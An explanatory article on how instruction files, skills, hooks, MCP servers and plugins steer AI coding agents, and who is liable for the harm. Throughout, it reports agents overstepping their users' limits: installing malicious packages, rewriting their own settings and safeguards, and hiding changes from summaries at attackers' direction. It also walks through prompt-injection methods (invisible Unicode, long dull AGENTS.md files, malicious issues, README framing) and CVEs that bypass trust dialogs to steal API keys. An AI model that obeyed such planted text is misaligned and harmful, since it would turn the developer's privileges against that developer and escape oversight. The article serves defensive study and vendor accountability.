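# Security of configuration files and plugins that direct AI agents, and liability for resulting harm

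## What files and plugins direct an AI agent, and why does it obey them?

A coding agent is a program that lets an AI model read files, edit them and run commands on a user's computer or server. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot. The company that makes and supplies the agent is its vendor. A user describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent works on it, sometimes for hours with nobody watching.

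People other than the user can also give an agent orders. A software project can contain files that the agent loads when it starts work in the project's folder, and users install add-ons that strangers wrote. Some of this material is advice in plain English, and some of it makes the computer run a program. The security of coding agents depends largely on who wrote the material and on what happens before anyone has read it.

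An AI agent consists of a model and a surrounding program. Anthropic calls this program the "harness" in its Claude Code glossary, and says that it opens files, runs commands, checks permissions and loads saved instructions. The model produces only text, including requests to use a tool, which the program then carries out or refuses. Some files direct the model and others direct the program, and the two kinds need quite different defences.

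### One session from start to finish

When a developer downloads a project and starts a coding agent in its folder for the first time, the agent shows a trust dialog, which asks whether the developer trusts the folder. If the developer accepts, the agent reads the project's settings, starts the helper programs listed there, and loads the project's written instructions into the conversation, all before the developer types anything. *Before the First Prompt* (Vaughan, 2026) describes the same sequence in Codex, where several of the items that load with a trusted project start processes immediately.

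The developer then gives the agent a task, such as "fix the failing tests". Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a loop of gathering context, acting and checking the result. The model might run the tests, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them and run the tests again. Each step is a tool call, in which the model writes a request, the program checks it against the user's permissions and carries it out, and the result goes back into the conversation for the model to read. One short instruction can lead to dozens of steps. Along the way, the model reads much that the developer has never seen, such as error messages, comments in the code and web pages.

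### Text that the model reads

An instruction file is a text file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that an agent loads as standing instructions for a project. Its legitimate use is to save a team from repeating routine information, such as where the database code is and that the tests must pass before anyone submits a change. CLAUDE.md is Claude Code's own file. Agents from several vendors use AGENTS.md, and Claude Code reads it when a project has no CLAUDE.md.

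A skill is a folder of written instructions, and often scripts, that teaches an agent a task. In *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins*, Kirschner (2026) imagines a skill that explains how an organisation prepares a software release. Claude Code shows the model only a short description of each skill at the start of a session and loads the full text when the skill is used.

The model obeys this material because the program puts it in the conversation, where it looks like instructions from the user, and vendors train their models to follow instructions. Claude Code delivers CLAUDE.md as a user message, after the vendor's own opening instructions, and the model reads it alongside whatever the user types. If there are several instruction files, the program joins them, and none overrides another. When a conversation grows too long, Claude Code replaces it with a summary, which may leave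 out orders that the user gave only in conversation. The project's main instruction file survives because the program reads it again from disk.

Still, nothing compels the model. It may follow the text, misread it or refuse.

In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in material an agent reads so that the agent will follow them. The instructions might be in a web page, a bug report, a source code comment or a tool's output. This works because the model receives all of these as text in one conversation and has to judge which text to obey. Vendors have added defences against this. Claude Code, for example, uses a separate model call to read most web pages and gives the main model only that call's answer. Anthropic still warns that "no system is completely immune to all attacks". Hostile instruction files are especially hard to handle because the agent is supposed to follow instruction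 files.

### Settings that the program executes

A settings file is a structured file that the agent's program, not the model, reads and acts on. In a harmless example from Anthropic, the file lets Claude Code run a developer's usual tests without asking permission and stops it from reading files where developers tend to keep passwords.

A hook is a command that a settings file tells the agent's program to run at a set moment, such as startup. Anthropic suggests hooks that send a desktop notification when the agent is waiting for the user, or that tidy a file's layout after each edit. Anthropic lists many other moments at which a hook can run, including just before a tool call, which the hook can block. A team that wants every file formatted can rely on a hook more than on an instruction file, because the hook runs whatever the model does. A stranger's hook runs just as reliably, since the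 model doesn't read it first and so cannot refuse it.

An MCP server is a program that gives an agent extra tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI systems to outside services. A server might let the agent search a team's issue tracker or query a database. Some servers run on a remote machine, while others run locally on the user's computer, where Claude Code starts them from a command in a configuration file. MCP servers therefore use both channels. Claude Code launches the local server without involving the model, and the server's tool descriptions and results then reach the model as text.

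The channels can also affect each other. A hook can return text that the program adds to the conversation. The reverse is probably more dangerous, because a model that follows a hostile passage can edit files in the project folder that other programs will later execute. Docker's *Workspace trust* lists build files, editor configuration and the scripts that version-control software runs among the things an agent can alter even inside Docker's sandbox. Docker recommends reviewing the agent's changes as if an untrusted contributor had sent them.

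*Config Files That Run Code*, published by SafeDep, a firm that sells software supply-chain security, points out that code editors and package installers, as well as AI agents, read files that can run commands. It calls such a file "an execution primitive, not metadata". Coding agents add more of these files to the average project, along with a model that text alone can steer.

### Whose settings win

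The same setting can appear in several files, so an agent needs an order of precedence. Claude Code uses the following order, from highest to lowest.

| Level | Who writes it | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Managed settings | The organisation's administrators | Every project on the machines they manage |
| Command line | The user, on starting the agent | That session only |
| Project, local file | The user | One project on one machine |
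| Project, shared file | Whoever wrote the project | Every copy of the project |
| User settings | The user | Every project on the user's machine |

Managed settings are fixed by an organisation's administrators, and a project or user cannot override them. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* describes several ways to deliver them, including a protected system folder, device-management software and Anthropic's own servers. For a few security settings, a stricter value set at a lower level, such as the project or user level, still applies.

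Project-scope settings are stored inside a project folder, so whoever wrote the project supplies them. Near the bottom of the table, the shared project file outranks the user's general preferences. This suits a team that wants common conventions. Anthropic's example is the one-line tips that Claude Code shows while it works. A developer who has turned them off everywhere will still see them in a project whose shared file turns them on. The same rule would be alarming for a setting that removes a safeguard, and Anthropic has made exceptions. Since version 2.1.257, for instance, a project file can no longer start a session in the mode that skips nearly all permission checks.

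Claude Code merges lists, however, so a project's list of pre-approved commands adds to the user's list instead of replacing it. The program applies refusals first, then rules that require asking the user, then approvals. An action the user has forbidden therefore stays forbidden, but a project can approve any action the user's rules don't cover, as long as the user has trusted the folder and no administrator has restricted approvals to managed settings.

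The local project file is in the project folder but belongs to the user, and Claude Code normally applies its approvals without waiting for trust. If version control tracks the file, which suggests that it came with the project, the trust requirement applies to it too.

### Trust, permission and containment

Claude Code ignores a project's pre-approved commands, most of its environment variables (named values that programs read when they start) and any extra plugin catalogues it declares until the user accepts the trust dialog. A project's rules that forbid actions apply immediately, which seems right, since a stranger can do little harm by adding restrictions. Google's *Trusted Folders* describes a similar arrangement in Gemini CLI, which does not connect to MCP servers in an untrusted folder.

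Accounts differ on how much a developer sets off by accepting once. Datadog Security Labs, the research arm of a company that sells monitoring and security software, traced startup in Codex 0.143.0 and Claude Code 2.1.185 and found that only command hooks got a second review among the routes it followed. Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, from another security firm, reports that Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI all start a project's MCP servers as soon as the developer accepts. But Anthropic's current documentation describes a separate approval prompt for servers in a project's MCP file, though it says some sessions skip the prompt. The accounts may describe different versions. Vaughan thinks Codex has the defences, and that the practical question is whether a developer's way of working switches them on.

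After the user grants trust, the permission mode decides which actions an agent may take without asking. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent stops before most edits, commands and network requests. Other modes approve file edits automatically or let the model plan without changing source files. In auto mode, which Anthropic has made the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions, a second model called a classifier reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes the classifier's targets as actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and the agent cannot make progress, the agent goes back to asking the user.

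All these modes govern actions the model initiates. A startup hook bypasses them because the model doesn't initiate it. A user can therefore choose the most cautious mode and still run a stranger's hook by trusting the folder.

A sandbox limits which files and network addresses a program can reach. The operating system enforces these limits, so they do not depend on a model's judgement. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers the shell commands that the model runs, while Docker's covers the whole agent. Without a sandbox, a command that the user approves can write anywhere the user's account can.

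A headless run has no person present to answer a dialog, and typically takes place on a server that tests proposed code changes. If its folder-trust feature is on, Gemini CLI stops with an error in an untrusted folder unless the operator has bypassed the check. Claude Code goes ahead without a dialog, but since version 2.1.302 it has by default denied any tool call that needs approval and lacks it. Anthropic also recommends running Claude Code on such servers in a "bare" mode that loads no hooks, plugins, MCP servers or instruction files from the project.

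### What an agent can reach

An agent on a developer's own machine normally runs with that developer's privileges. Anthropic writes, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." A working programmer's privileges cover the source code of other projects, the keys that open other machines and, if the programmer has signed in to a cloud provider, quite possibly the employer's servers and databases. A credential-stealing program that SafeDep decoded in June 2026 searched for secrets for Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's cloud services, GitHub and the package registry npm, which suggests what attackers expect to find on such a machine.

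Claude Code also stores transcripts of its sessions. Anthropic says these are unencrypted, so any password that a command prints is saved to disk in plain text. Claude Code deletes the transcripts after 30 days by default.

Claude Code can undo edits that its editing tools make to local files, but not changes to a remote database. Sessions in Anthropic's cloud can access less because each runs in an isolated virtual machine, with limited network access and a short-lived credential in place of the user's real GitHub credential.

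### Plugins, marketplaces and Agent Plugins 1.0

Few users assemble these parts by hand. A plugin is an installable package that can bundle skills, hooks and MCP servers. A small example plugin from OpenAI contains a server that searches its developer documentation and a skill with instructions for the agent to use that server and link its sources. A single installation can put a stranger's material into both channels. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* advises users to review the publisher, source, requested access and configured commands before installing a plugin.

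A marketplace is a catalogue from which users install plugins or skills. Apache Magpie, an Apache Software Foundation project, provides marketplace entries for convenience. Each entry points to a particular released version, but the signed source release remains the official one. Not every publisher has a signed release. Vendors may also list tools without checking their security. Anthropic, for example, reviews the connectors in its directory against its own criteria but does not security-audit any MCP server.

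Until August 2026 each vendor packaged plugins in its own format. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) explains that plugin authors kept a separate manifest (the file that describes a package) for each agent, even when the contents were identical. On 6 August a committee from Amazon, Cursor, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel published a common format, Agent Plugins 1.0.0. Hou, Wang and Blount (2026) announced in *Agent Plugins package your skills, tools, and more* that Google was joining the group. Vercel's *Introducing Agent Plugins 1.0.0* lists ChatGPT and Codex, Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Kiro and VS Code as supporting the format at launch, but does not list Claude Code.

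Under the specification, a plugin is a folder with a manifest at its top level. The manifest has ten possible fields, but only the plugin's name and an identifier for the specification version are required. The author's name is optional free text. No field is for a signature or cryptographic fingerprint, so the manifest alone cannot establish who wrote a plugin or whether someone has altered it.

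The standard covers only two kinds of component, skills and MCP servers, each in a fixed place in the folder. The committee left out hooks, commands, rules and several other types because vendors' formats for them still differ too much. A plugin can still carry hooks in a folder reserved for one vendor's agent, and that vendor decides how they behave. Leaving hooks out of the common format adds only limited safety, because a local MCP server is already a program that the agent starts on the user's machine.

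Under the specification's security rules, an agent must reject any packaged file whose path leads outside the plugin's folder, including through a link. The command that starts a local server must name a single program, not a line of shell script, and connections to remote servers must use encryption. But the program can be one already on the user's machine, and its arguments are unrestricted text. The specification states that its path rules "do not sandbox a plugin subprocess". Each agent also determines whether the server receives the user's environment variables, where many developers keep their keys.

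The specification leaves installation, distribution and permissions to each agent and defines no marketplace format. The same package can therefore be reviewed carefully in one agent and hardly at all in another.

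## How can a text file of instructions turn an agent against its user?

A coding agent can run commands, usually with all the privileges of the developer who started it, so an attacker who gets the agent to follow instructions in a text file doesn't need to break into the computer. Unlike a malicious hook, this attack works only if the model reads the text and acts on it.

### Why the model cannot tell whose orders it is reading

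Programmers have faced a similar problem with databases. If a website pastes a customer's name into a database command, the customer can type a command in place of a name. The usual fix is to send the command and the name separately, so that the database never interprets the name as a command. Today's language models have no real equivalent. The agent's program can label one passage as the user's message and another as the contents of a file. The model has learned to give weight to these labels, but nothing forces it to do so.

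A vendor can train a model to use an ordinary web page for information and ignore any orders in it. Models sometimes break this rule, but the rule is clear. No such rule works for an instruction file, because the model has to obey the line about running the tests and disobey the line about installing a stranger's package, when both are in the same file and nothing shows who wrote either. Prompt Security, a firm that sells AI security products, says that a developer sees the file as documentation while the agent treats it as policy.

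Malicious code can also write an instruction file itself, so an attacker doesn't always need to get one past the developer. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which the company's security team built a malicious code library that wrote its own AGENTS.md when Codex prepared a project. The file told Codex to add a five-minute delay to the developer's program and leave the change out of its summary. OpenAI replied that this did not add significantly to the risk of a compromised library. That seems fair, since such a library can already run code, but Codex has a design fault in that it trusts a file written during setup as much as one the team has reviewed. NVIDIA, which offers security tools, recommends locking every library to an exact version and watching instruction files for unexpected changes.

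### Instructions in invisible characters

Pillar Security, another firm that sells AI security products, publicised an early attack of this kind in March 2025. Karliner (2025), in *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor*, called it the "Rules File Backdoor", after Cursor's name for its instruction files.

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes invisible characters for legitimate uses such as controlling the direction of text in languages written from right to left. Pillar used them to hide instructions in a rules file. A human reviewer saw only harmless guidelines for writing web pages, but the model also read the hidden instructions. When the researchers asked Cursor for a simple page, it followed those instructions by adding a script from a site the attacker controlled and leaving the script out of its reply. Pillar showed that the same attack worked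 in GitHub Copilot.

The characters were also invisible on the GitHub page where maintainers approve proposed changes, so even a careful reviewer could have accepted the file. Every contributor's agent would then have loaded it, and copies of the project would have included it.

Cursor replied that the risk was the users' responsibility, and kept to this after Pillar sent more detail. GitHub at first said that users were responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions, but on 1 May 2025 it began to show a warning on its website when a file contains hidden Unicode text. The warning addresses the fault, which is that the reviewer and the model were getting different texts, but it doesn't help someone who reads the file in another program. A vendor could also have the agent remove such characters before passing the text to the model.

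Pillar published demonstrations without a success rate, so its report shows that the attack was possible but gives little evidence of how reliable it was. Attackers still hide text, and *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026), a survey of hidden text on GitHub addressed to AI agents, identified 43 attacks. But several of the more recent attacks use text that anyone could read, presumably because the attackers assume nobody will read it.

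### How often agents comply

*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) was the first large attempt to measure the problem. The researchers wrote 314 malicious instructions covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They took five instruction files from a popular online collection, planted one malicious instruction at a time, and asked the agent to reorganise a matching open-source project according to the file. In Cursor's Auto mode, which chooses a model for the user, the agent ran a command that fitted the attacker's aim in 67% to 84% of cases, depending on the project.

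On one of the five projects, the researchers also compared Cursor with GitHub Copilot. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the attacks succeeded 69% of the time in Cursor and 52% in Copilot. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 77% and 41%. The program around the model therefore seems to matter a good deal, although the researchers ran each test only once.

The researchers measured these rates with automatic approval turned on in both products and the lists of forbidden commands left empty, so the model itself was almost the only safeguard. They justify this by saying that developers often work with automatic approval, which is plausible. They counted an attack as successful even if the agent ran only part of the intended command, but when they checked a sample by hand, about 90% of the successful attacks had run in full. The fault lies in combining a downloaded instruction file with unrestricted commands,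 which could be avoided by requiring approval for commands or confining them to a sandbox.

Attack text can also arrive in an issue, which is a bug report or request that anyone can file on many public projects. In *IssueTrojanBench*, Singh, Yang and Chen (2026) tested Cursor, Claude Code and Codex Desktop on malicious issues. They made 696 variants of six ordinary issues in two Python projects by combining four kinds of attack with six places to put the text, such as a comment or an attached PDF. They ran each variant on six pairings of agent and model, and the agents carried out the attack in 66.5% of the 4,176 runs.

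The kind of attack made a large difference. According to Daniel Vaughan's *IssueTrojanBench* (2026), a commentary that shares the study's title, agents installed a disguised package in 96.6% of runs but started a program that would overload the computer in only 24.9%. In 84.7% of the relevant runs, they edited the project's own instruction or rules files to weaken its safeguards. This last result is worrying because an agent may read an issue once but loads an instruction file in every later session. Vaughan recommends treating AGENTS.md as code, so that a person reviews every change and the agent cannot write to the file during automated runs.

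The model itself stopped all 1,400 blocked attacks, and the agents' own defences stopped none. The model refused outright in 83% of these cases and treated the source of the text as untrustworthy in the rest. Putting markers around outside text to show that it was untrusted offered little protection in the researchers' tests.

The agents' defences stopped nothing in the benchmark, but this is less damning than it sounds because the researchers ran the agents in autonomous mode. They also tested Codex's desktop app rather than its command-line version. Daniel Vaughan argues that the command-line version's sandbox would have blocked the package installations by cutting off network access. He bases this on the sandbox's design, and the benchmark did not test it.

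The size of the benchmark is also a little misleading, because its 696 variants seem to behave like many copies of a few tests. The success rate was the same, 72.2%, for five of the six places where the text was put, and changing the language or capitalisation made no difference. *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents*, by Promptfoo, which sells tools for testing AI systems, warns against reading the results as a ranking of vendors or as a success rate for real issues.

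### The file in the Downloads folder

In October 2026, an attack of this kind turned up on a real user's computer. Forever Security, a firm whose software monitors AI agents, had blocked a customer's coding agent from installing function-color, a known malicious package from the npm registry. The firm's researchers, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, traced the instruction to install it to an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* reports that the file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines and that nobody knew how it had got there.

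Weizman and Samet suspect that the customer's file came from a website. Many browsers save downloads to that folder without asking where each file should go, so a web page can put a file there without a click. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports that the news site BleepingComputer checked a demonstration page, which delivered a harmless file this way. The check confirms that the method works but doesn't establish how the customer's file arrived. An operating system asks for confirmation before running a program from the internet, but there is no reason for it to do so with plain text.

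Codex follows an AGENTS.md only in a trusted folder, and Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there. The researchers opened Codex in a Downloads folder containing the planted file and gave it an unrelated task. Before starting it, Codex added an entry to its own settings and installed the package that the file named. It ran the attacker's program in more than 90% of attempts. Most attempts used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package once, in an isolated virtual machine. The altered settings applied to the whole computer, so every later Codex session, in any project, also started the attacker's program.

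The rate must depend heavily on how the researchers configured Codex. According to a March 2026 copy of OpenAI's *Codex* documentation, the agent runs by default with no network access and in a sandbox that typically limits it to the current folder. Downloading a package and editing settings for the whole computer would exceed both limits. Presumably the tests used looser settings, or someone approved the steps.

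Weizman and Samet also tested Claude Code with a CLAUDE.md they wrote themselves, inspired by the attacker's file but with a different aim. It contained instructions to make a small settings change, which they presented as part of a company's internal network. The change sent Claude Code's traffic to a server the researchers controlled instead of to Anthropic. Claude Code normally asks a person to approve such a change and often refuses suspicious ones, but it complied about half of the time. Each request then carried the user's login token, which was enough to take over the account. In about a fifth of tests, the researchers could also run code on the computer within the same session. The 50% rate can't be fairly compared with the other product's 90%, since the files and the goals were different.

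Help Net Security quotes the researchers: "There is nothing here for OpenAI or Anthropic to patch", because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as intended. Clubic reports that both vendors advise users to start the agent in the project's folder, never in Downloads, and to keep approvals and the sandbox on.

Vendors bear some responsibility, because letting an agent rewrite its own settings when a file tells it to is a design choice, even if obeying instruction files is the agent's job. Vendors could make those settings read-only to the agent, as Daniel Vaughan says Codex's command-line sandbox already does for its settings folders. They could also have the agent ask the user before obeying an instruction file from the web, as operating systems do before running downloaded programs.

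Many users apparently expose themselves by running a coding agent in the Downloads folder. About half the customers of Forever, a security firm, do this at least sometimes. Playtech's *Un simplu fișier descărcat de pe internet poate transforma ChatGPT Codex* reports more than 1,300 Claude Code sessions that began there. About a quarter of agent sessions in Forever's data open a browser, so an agent could fetch the file that later misdirects it, with nobody watching. Forever's customers are not a random sample of developers, though, and the firm benefits from the alarm.

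### Why a long, dull document works

The planted AGENTS.md was 13 kilobytes, or several pages of text. The researchers say that its length and mundane tone made agents more likely to follow it, and that agents refuse a short request to install the same package.

Whether a model refuses a request depends largely on how the request looks in context. An instruction to install an unknown package looks suspicious on its own because it has no visible purpose. The same instruction in the middle of several pages about coding style and testing looks like an ordinary setup step, which projects often require. It also comes after pages of sensible advice that the model was right to follow. The file's length probably deters people from reading it as well. But the planted file was both long and dull, so its success does not show how much each quality contributed.

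Liu and colleagues tested framing more directly, using 20 of their malicious instructions. When they presented the malicious step as a necessary part of debugging, most of the attacks succeeded. When they removed some of that framing, only one of the 20 succeeded in one version and none in another. The developer's wording of the task hardly mattered, as between 15 and 19 attacks succeeded each time. The framing in this experiment was short and forceful, so attacks can evidently work without a dull tone. The successful versions all give a believable reason for the step.

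Researchers have found the same weakness in README files, which introduce most software projects. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* reports that agents sent out sensitive data in up to 85% of test cases when harmful steps were written as normal setup. An attacker can also split a harmful task across several requests. *MOSAIC-Bench* (2026) simulates an attacker who writes a series of routine work tickets, none of which expresses a harmful purpose, and the coding agent creates a security hole by completing them all.

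The Hacker News' *Top AI Agents Built to Catch Malicious Code Can Be Tricked* (2026) describes a July 2026 demonstration by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation. Its researchers added a few files to a copy of a well-known code library and then asked Claude Code and Codex to test the library's security. A short note in the README recommended a checking script, which secretly started the attacker's program. The agents ran the script as part of the test. Claude Code can recognise a crude attack, since it had earlier stopped a blunt instruction to delete all the code in another project.

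AI Now's attack needed Claude Code's auto mode or the equivalent in Codex. Both were optional at the time, but Claude Code's terminal sessions now start in auto mode, so the attack threatens more people. AI Now doesn't expect a software patch to solve the problem and recommends that people change how they use the agents. At a minimum, an agent should inspect a stranger's code only on an isolated machine with nothing worth stealing.

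### Can anyone cure prompt injection?

If attacks succeed by looking legitimate, better training might not be enough. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue that the usual view of prompt injection as instructions hidden in data is too simple. In one of their examples, an email asks an assistant for a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. The email may contain nothing that looks like an attack. Whether it is one depends on whether the approval is real. An agent could avoid being fooled by ignoring all such statements, but then it would fail to act on the true ones.

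Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian borrow a framework from privacy theory called contextual integrity, which judges a flow of information by who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and under what authority it moves. They apply the same five criteria to an agent's actions. In their account, a prompt injection gives the agent false information about one of the five that would make the action appropriate if it were true.

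Suppose an agent has checked everything it can and still cannot tell a genuine request from one an attacker has forged. Because it sees the same evidence in both cases, it must act on both requests with the same probability, *p*. It therefore falls for the attack with probability *p* and wrongly blocks the genuine request with probability 1 − *p*. These two error rates always add up to 1, however intelligent the agent is.

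The false company network in the Claude Code test is a good example. Some companies do route AI traffic through their own server, and a new employee's agent might learn of this from an instruction file. An agent that cannot check the server's address and complies half of the time will accept half of the forged instructions and refuse half of the legitimate ones.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian support the argument with experiments on an email assistant whose user had not authorised it to send anything. A second model wrote emails to make sending look appropriate and revised them after each failure. It succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for emails written without this process. It most often succeeded by inventing an earlier message from the user. Two commercial-style prompt-injection filters did no better, or barely better, than chance at distinguishing emails that claimed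 a false authority from neutral ones.

The theorem is sound, but it proves less than the paper's title might suggest. The two researchers state that it does not prove indistinguishable pairs will always exist, since that depends on what the agent can verify. If a company signed its instruction files cryptographically, or an administrator fixed the network address in managed settings, a forged file would no longer look like the genuine one. The agent can also ask the user. Each check covers only some of the claims an attacker could make, so the researchers expect the problem to persist for fully autonomous agents.

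The theorem also applies to people. A new employee who receives a perfectly forged handbook will follow it, yet companies still function, mainly because they limit what a new employee can do alone. The theorem also doesn't measure how much useful work a restriction would prevent. Hardly any coding task requires an agent to redirect its own traffic, so a vendor could stop project files from doing this with little effect on most users. Stopping them from installing packages would disrupt more work, since installing packages is a normal part of coding.

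In one of the paper's experiments, researchers gave an assistant an email thread that mixed a permitted request with a forbidden one. GPT-5.4 carried out the forbidden request in 34% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. Both rates fell to zero when the user stated plainly that messages to outsiders needed approval, which is fairly encouraging. However, the threads contained no deliberate deception, so the result is better evidence that clear limits help than that the assistants can resist an attacker.

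### Do newer models refuse more often?

In *IssueTrojanBench*, attacks succeeded in 84.8% of runs with GPT-5.3 Codex, 73.6% with the newer GPT-5.4 and 41.1% with Sonnet 4.6. When Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested other models with the emails that had worked best against Sonnet 4.6, 89.3% succeeded against GPT-5.2 and 63.3% against GPT-5.4.

The trend is not steady, though. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) tested malicious text in project files and found the following success rates when the user worded the task in the standard way.

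| Task | Codex with GPT-5.4 | Codex with GPT-5.5 | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare the environment | 31.0% | 25.0% | 5.6% |
| Run the tests | 51.3% | 45.0% | 12.5% |
| Fix a bug | 5.0% | 15.0% | 2.6% |
| Add a feature | 10.0% | 17.5% | 2.6% |

In Codex, the newer model did better on the first two tasks and worse on the other two. The difference between vendors is larger than that between versions. The surrounding program also matters. On the first task, 17.1% of the attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded in OpenCode, another coding agent, compared with 31.0% in Codex.

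AI Now's demonstration is the strongest evidence on the other side. Its researchers wrote the attack for Sonnet 4.6, but the same files also worked against GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. Sometimes a newer model detected the mismatch between the attacker's program and its supposed source code but went ahead anyway. AI Now concludes that a model update cannot fix the problem. One attack on four models is limited evidence for such a general claim, but it shows that a model can become better at detecting something wrong without becoming safer.

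Most of these rates come from models that vendors have since replaced, and Daniel Vaughan notes that *IssueTrojanBench* predates GPT-6 Astra, so current rates may well be lower. But an attacker can leave one file where thousands of agents will read it. If the file works in 5% of sessions and 1,000 developers open the project, about 50 are compromised. An attacker can also revise the text after each failure, as the model in the email experiment did, and success rates for a fixed set of attacks do not measure the effect of those revisions.

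## How can a settings file run an attacker's program without the model's involvement?

Until December 2025, a stranger's project could make Claude Code send its traffic, along with the user's key, to a server the stranger controlled. The attack needed one entry in a settings file. Claude Code applied that entry before the model read anything, so the model could not refuse. The October 2026 test with a planted CLAUDE.md had the same aim, but it worked only when the model cooperated.

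The agent's own software launches the attacker's program, so better model training doesn't prevent this kind of attack, and neither do permission modes or a sandbox around the model's commands. The user's main protection is the trust dialog, but most of the flaws below let a project's files take effect before the user answered it.

### Where each flaw struck

Vendors and researchers track security flaws by CVE number, an identifier in a public catalogue. The table shows Claude Code's startup steps in simplified order, with the flaws researchers found at each one. Ideally, a stranger's files could not run or change anything before the trust dialog.

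| Startup step | What a hostile project could do | Flaw and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Check for other tools | Run a program through another tool's settings | CVE-2025-65099, published November 2025 |
| Ask Git about the project | Run a program through Git's settings | Fixed in 2.0.71, back in 2.1.193, fixed again in 2.1.196 |
| Decide whether to show the trust dialog | Suppress the dialog | CVE-2026-33068, fixed in 2.1.53; CVE-2026-40068, published April 2026 |
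| Contact Anthropic | Redirect traffic and collect the user's key | CVE-2026-21852, fixed December 2025 |
| Start MCP servers | Start a program while the dialog waits for an answer | CVE-2025-59536, fixed in 1.0.111 |
| **User accepts the trust dialog** | | |
| Run startup hooks | Run a command without a clear warning | Clearer warning, August 2025 |
| Send the model its first request | Attempt a prompt injection | No complete fix |

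Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), who work for the security vendor Check Point, describe three of these flaws in *Caught in the Hook*. They began with a startup hook that opened the computer's calculator. The trust dialog at the time said that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission", so they expected it to ask again before running the hook, but the calculator opened as soon as they accepted the dialog. They told Anthropic in July 2025, and Anthropic had written a more explicit warning by 26 August.

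The new warning also covered MCP servers, which led the researchers to CVE-2025-59536. Claude Code had a setting that approved a project's MCP servers in advance, so that each member of a team wouldn't have to. The project's own settings file could contain this setting, so a hostile project could supply both a server and its approval. When the researchers tried this, the calculator opened on top of the trust dialog before they had answered it. They reported the flaw on 3 September 2025, and Anthropic fixed it on 22 September by requiring the user's approval before servers start, whatever the project's settings say. MITRE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), the official record, gives 1.0.111 as the first safe version.

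CVE-2026-21852 let a project redirect Claude Code's traffic by changing the setting that holds the network address for Anthropic's service. Claude Code sent several requests before the user had answered the trust dialog, and each one carried the user's full API key, the secret Anthropic uses to identify and bill a customer. Anthropic received the report on 28 October 2025. Its fix holds back all requests until the user trusts the folder. Donenfeld and Vanunu date the fix to 28 December but don't give a version number. Anthropic published the CVE on 21 January 2026.

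This flaw did not run a program on the victim's computer, but it could do more damage than the flaws that did. Anthropic lets a team's keys access the same storage area. With one stolen key, the researchers could read files that other developers had uploaded, despite a rule against downloading them. A thief could also have deleted the team's files or run up its bill.

CVE-2026-33068 let a project's settings file choose a permission mode that made Claude Code skip the workspace trust dialog. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, versions before 2.1.53 worked out the permission mode before deciding whether to show the dialog, and the project's settings file was one of the places they looked. The official record, MITRE's *Claude Code has a Workspace Trust Dialog Bypass via Repo-Controlled Settings File* (2026), dates from 20 March 2026 and classes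 the fault as reliance on untrusted inputs in a security decision. Anthropic later banned project files from choosing the most permissive mode, which is probably the more durable kind of fix because it doesn't depend on the order in which the program does things.

A similar flaw followed a month later. Git, the program most developers use to record a project's history, lets several working copies of a project share one history, and a small file in each copy gives the location of that history. GitLab's *CVE-2026-40068* (2026) explains that Claude Code used this file to decide whether the user had already trusted a folder, without checking the file's contents. An attacker who knew or guessed the name of a folder the victim trusted could put that name in a hostile project's file, and the project's hooks would then run immediately. As with CVE-2026-33068, Claude Code relied on the project's own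 files to judge whether the project was safe.

Even checking a program's version could be dangerous. GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) describes how Claude Code ran Yarn, a package installer, to find out which version the user had. Yarn reads a project's settings before it prints its version, and those settings can load other programs.

### How a performance feature of Git runs code

Git normally checks every file in a project to find what has changed, which is slow when there are many thousands. Developers can therefore name a helper program that watches the files and lists the ones Git should check. Git stores the helper's name in a settings file in the project's hidden Git folder and starts the helper whenever it needs an up-to-date list, including when someone asks for the project's status.

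An attacker can put the name of their own program in a Git settings file, and Git will run it when a coding agent requests the repository's status. Coding agents make this request at startup to tell the model which version of the code the developer is working on. The request is harmless in itself, so it gives a permission check no grounds to block it.

The attack works only if the project arrives as a ready-made folder, for example in a zip archive or on a shared drive. Heaton (2026), in *The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it*, lists some ordinary occasions when developers receive such folders, such as a client sending code for review or a job applicant submitting a coding test. When a developer instead clones a project, which means downloading it with Git, Git writes a new settings file on the developer's machine and doesn't copy the attacker's. The flaws in Claude Code's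 own settings were easier to exploit because an ordinary clone includes those settings files.

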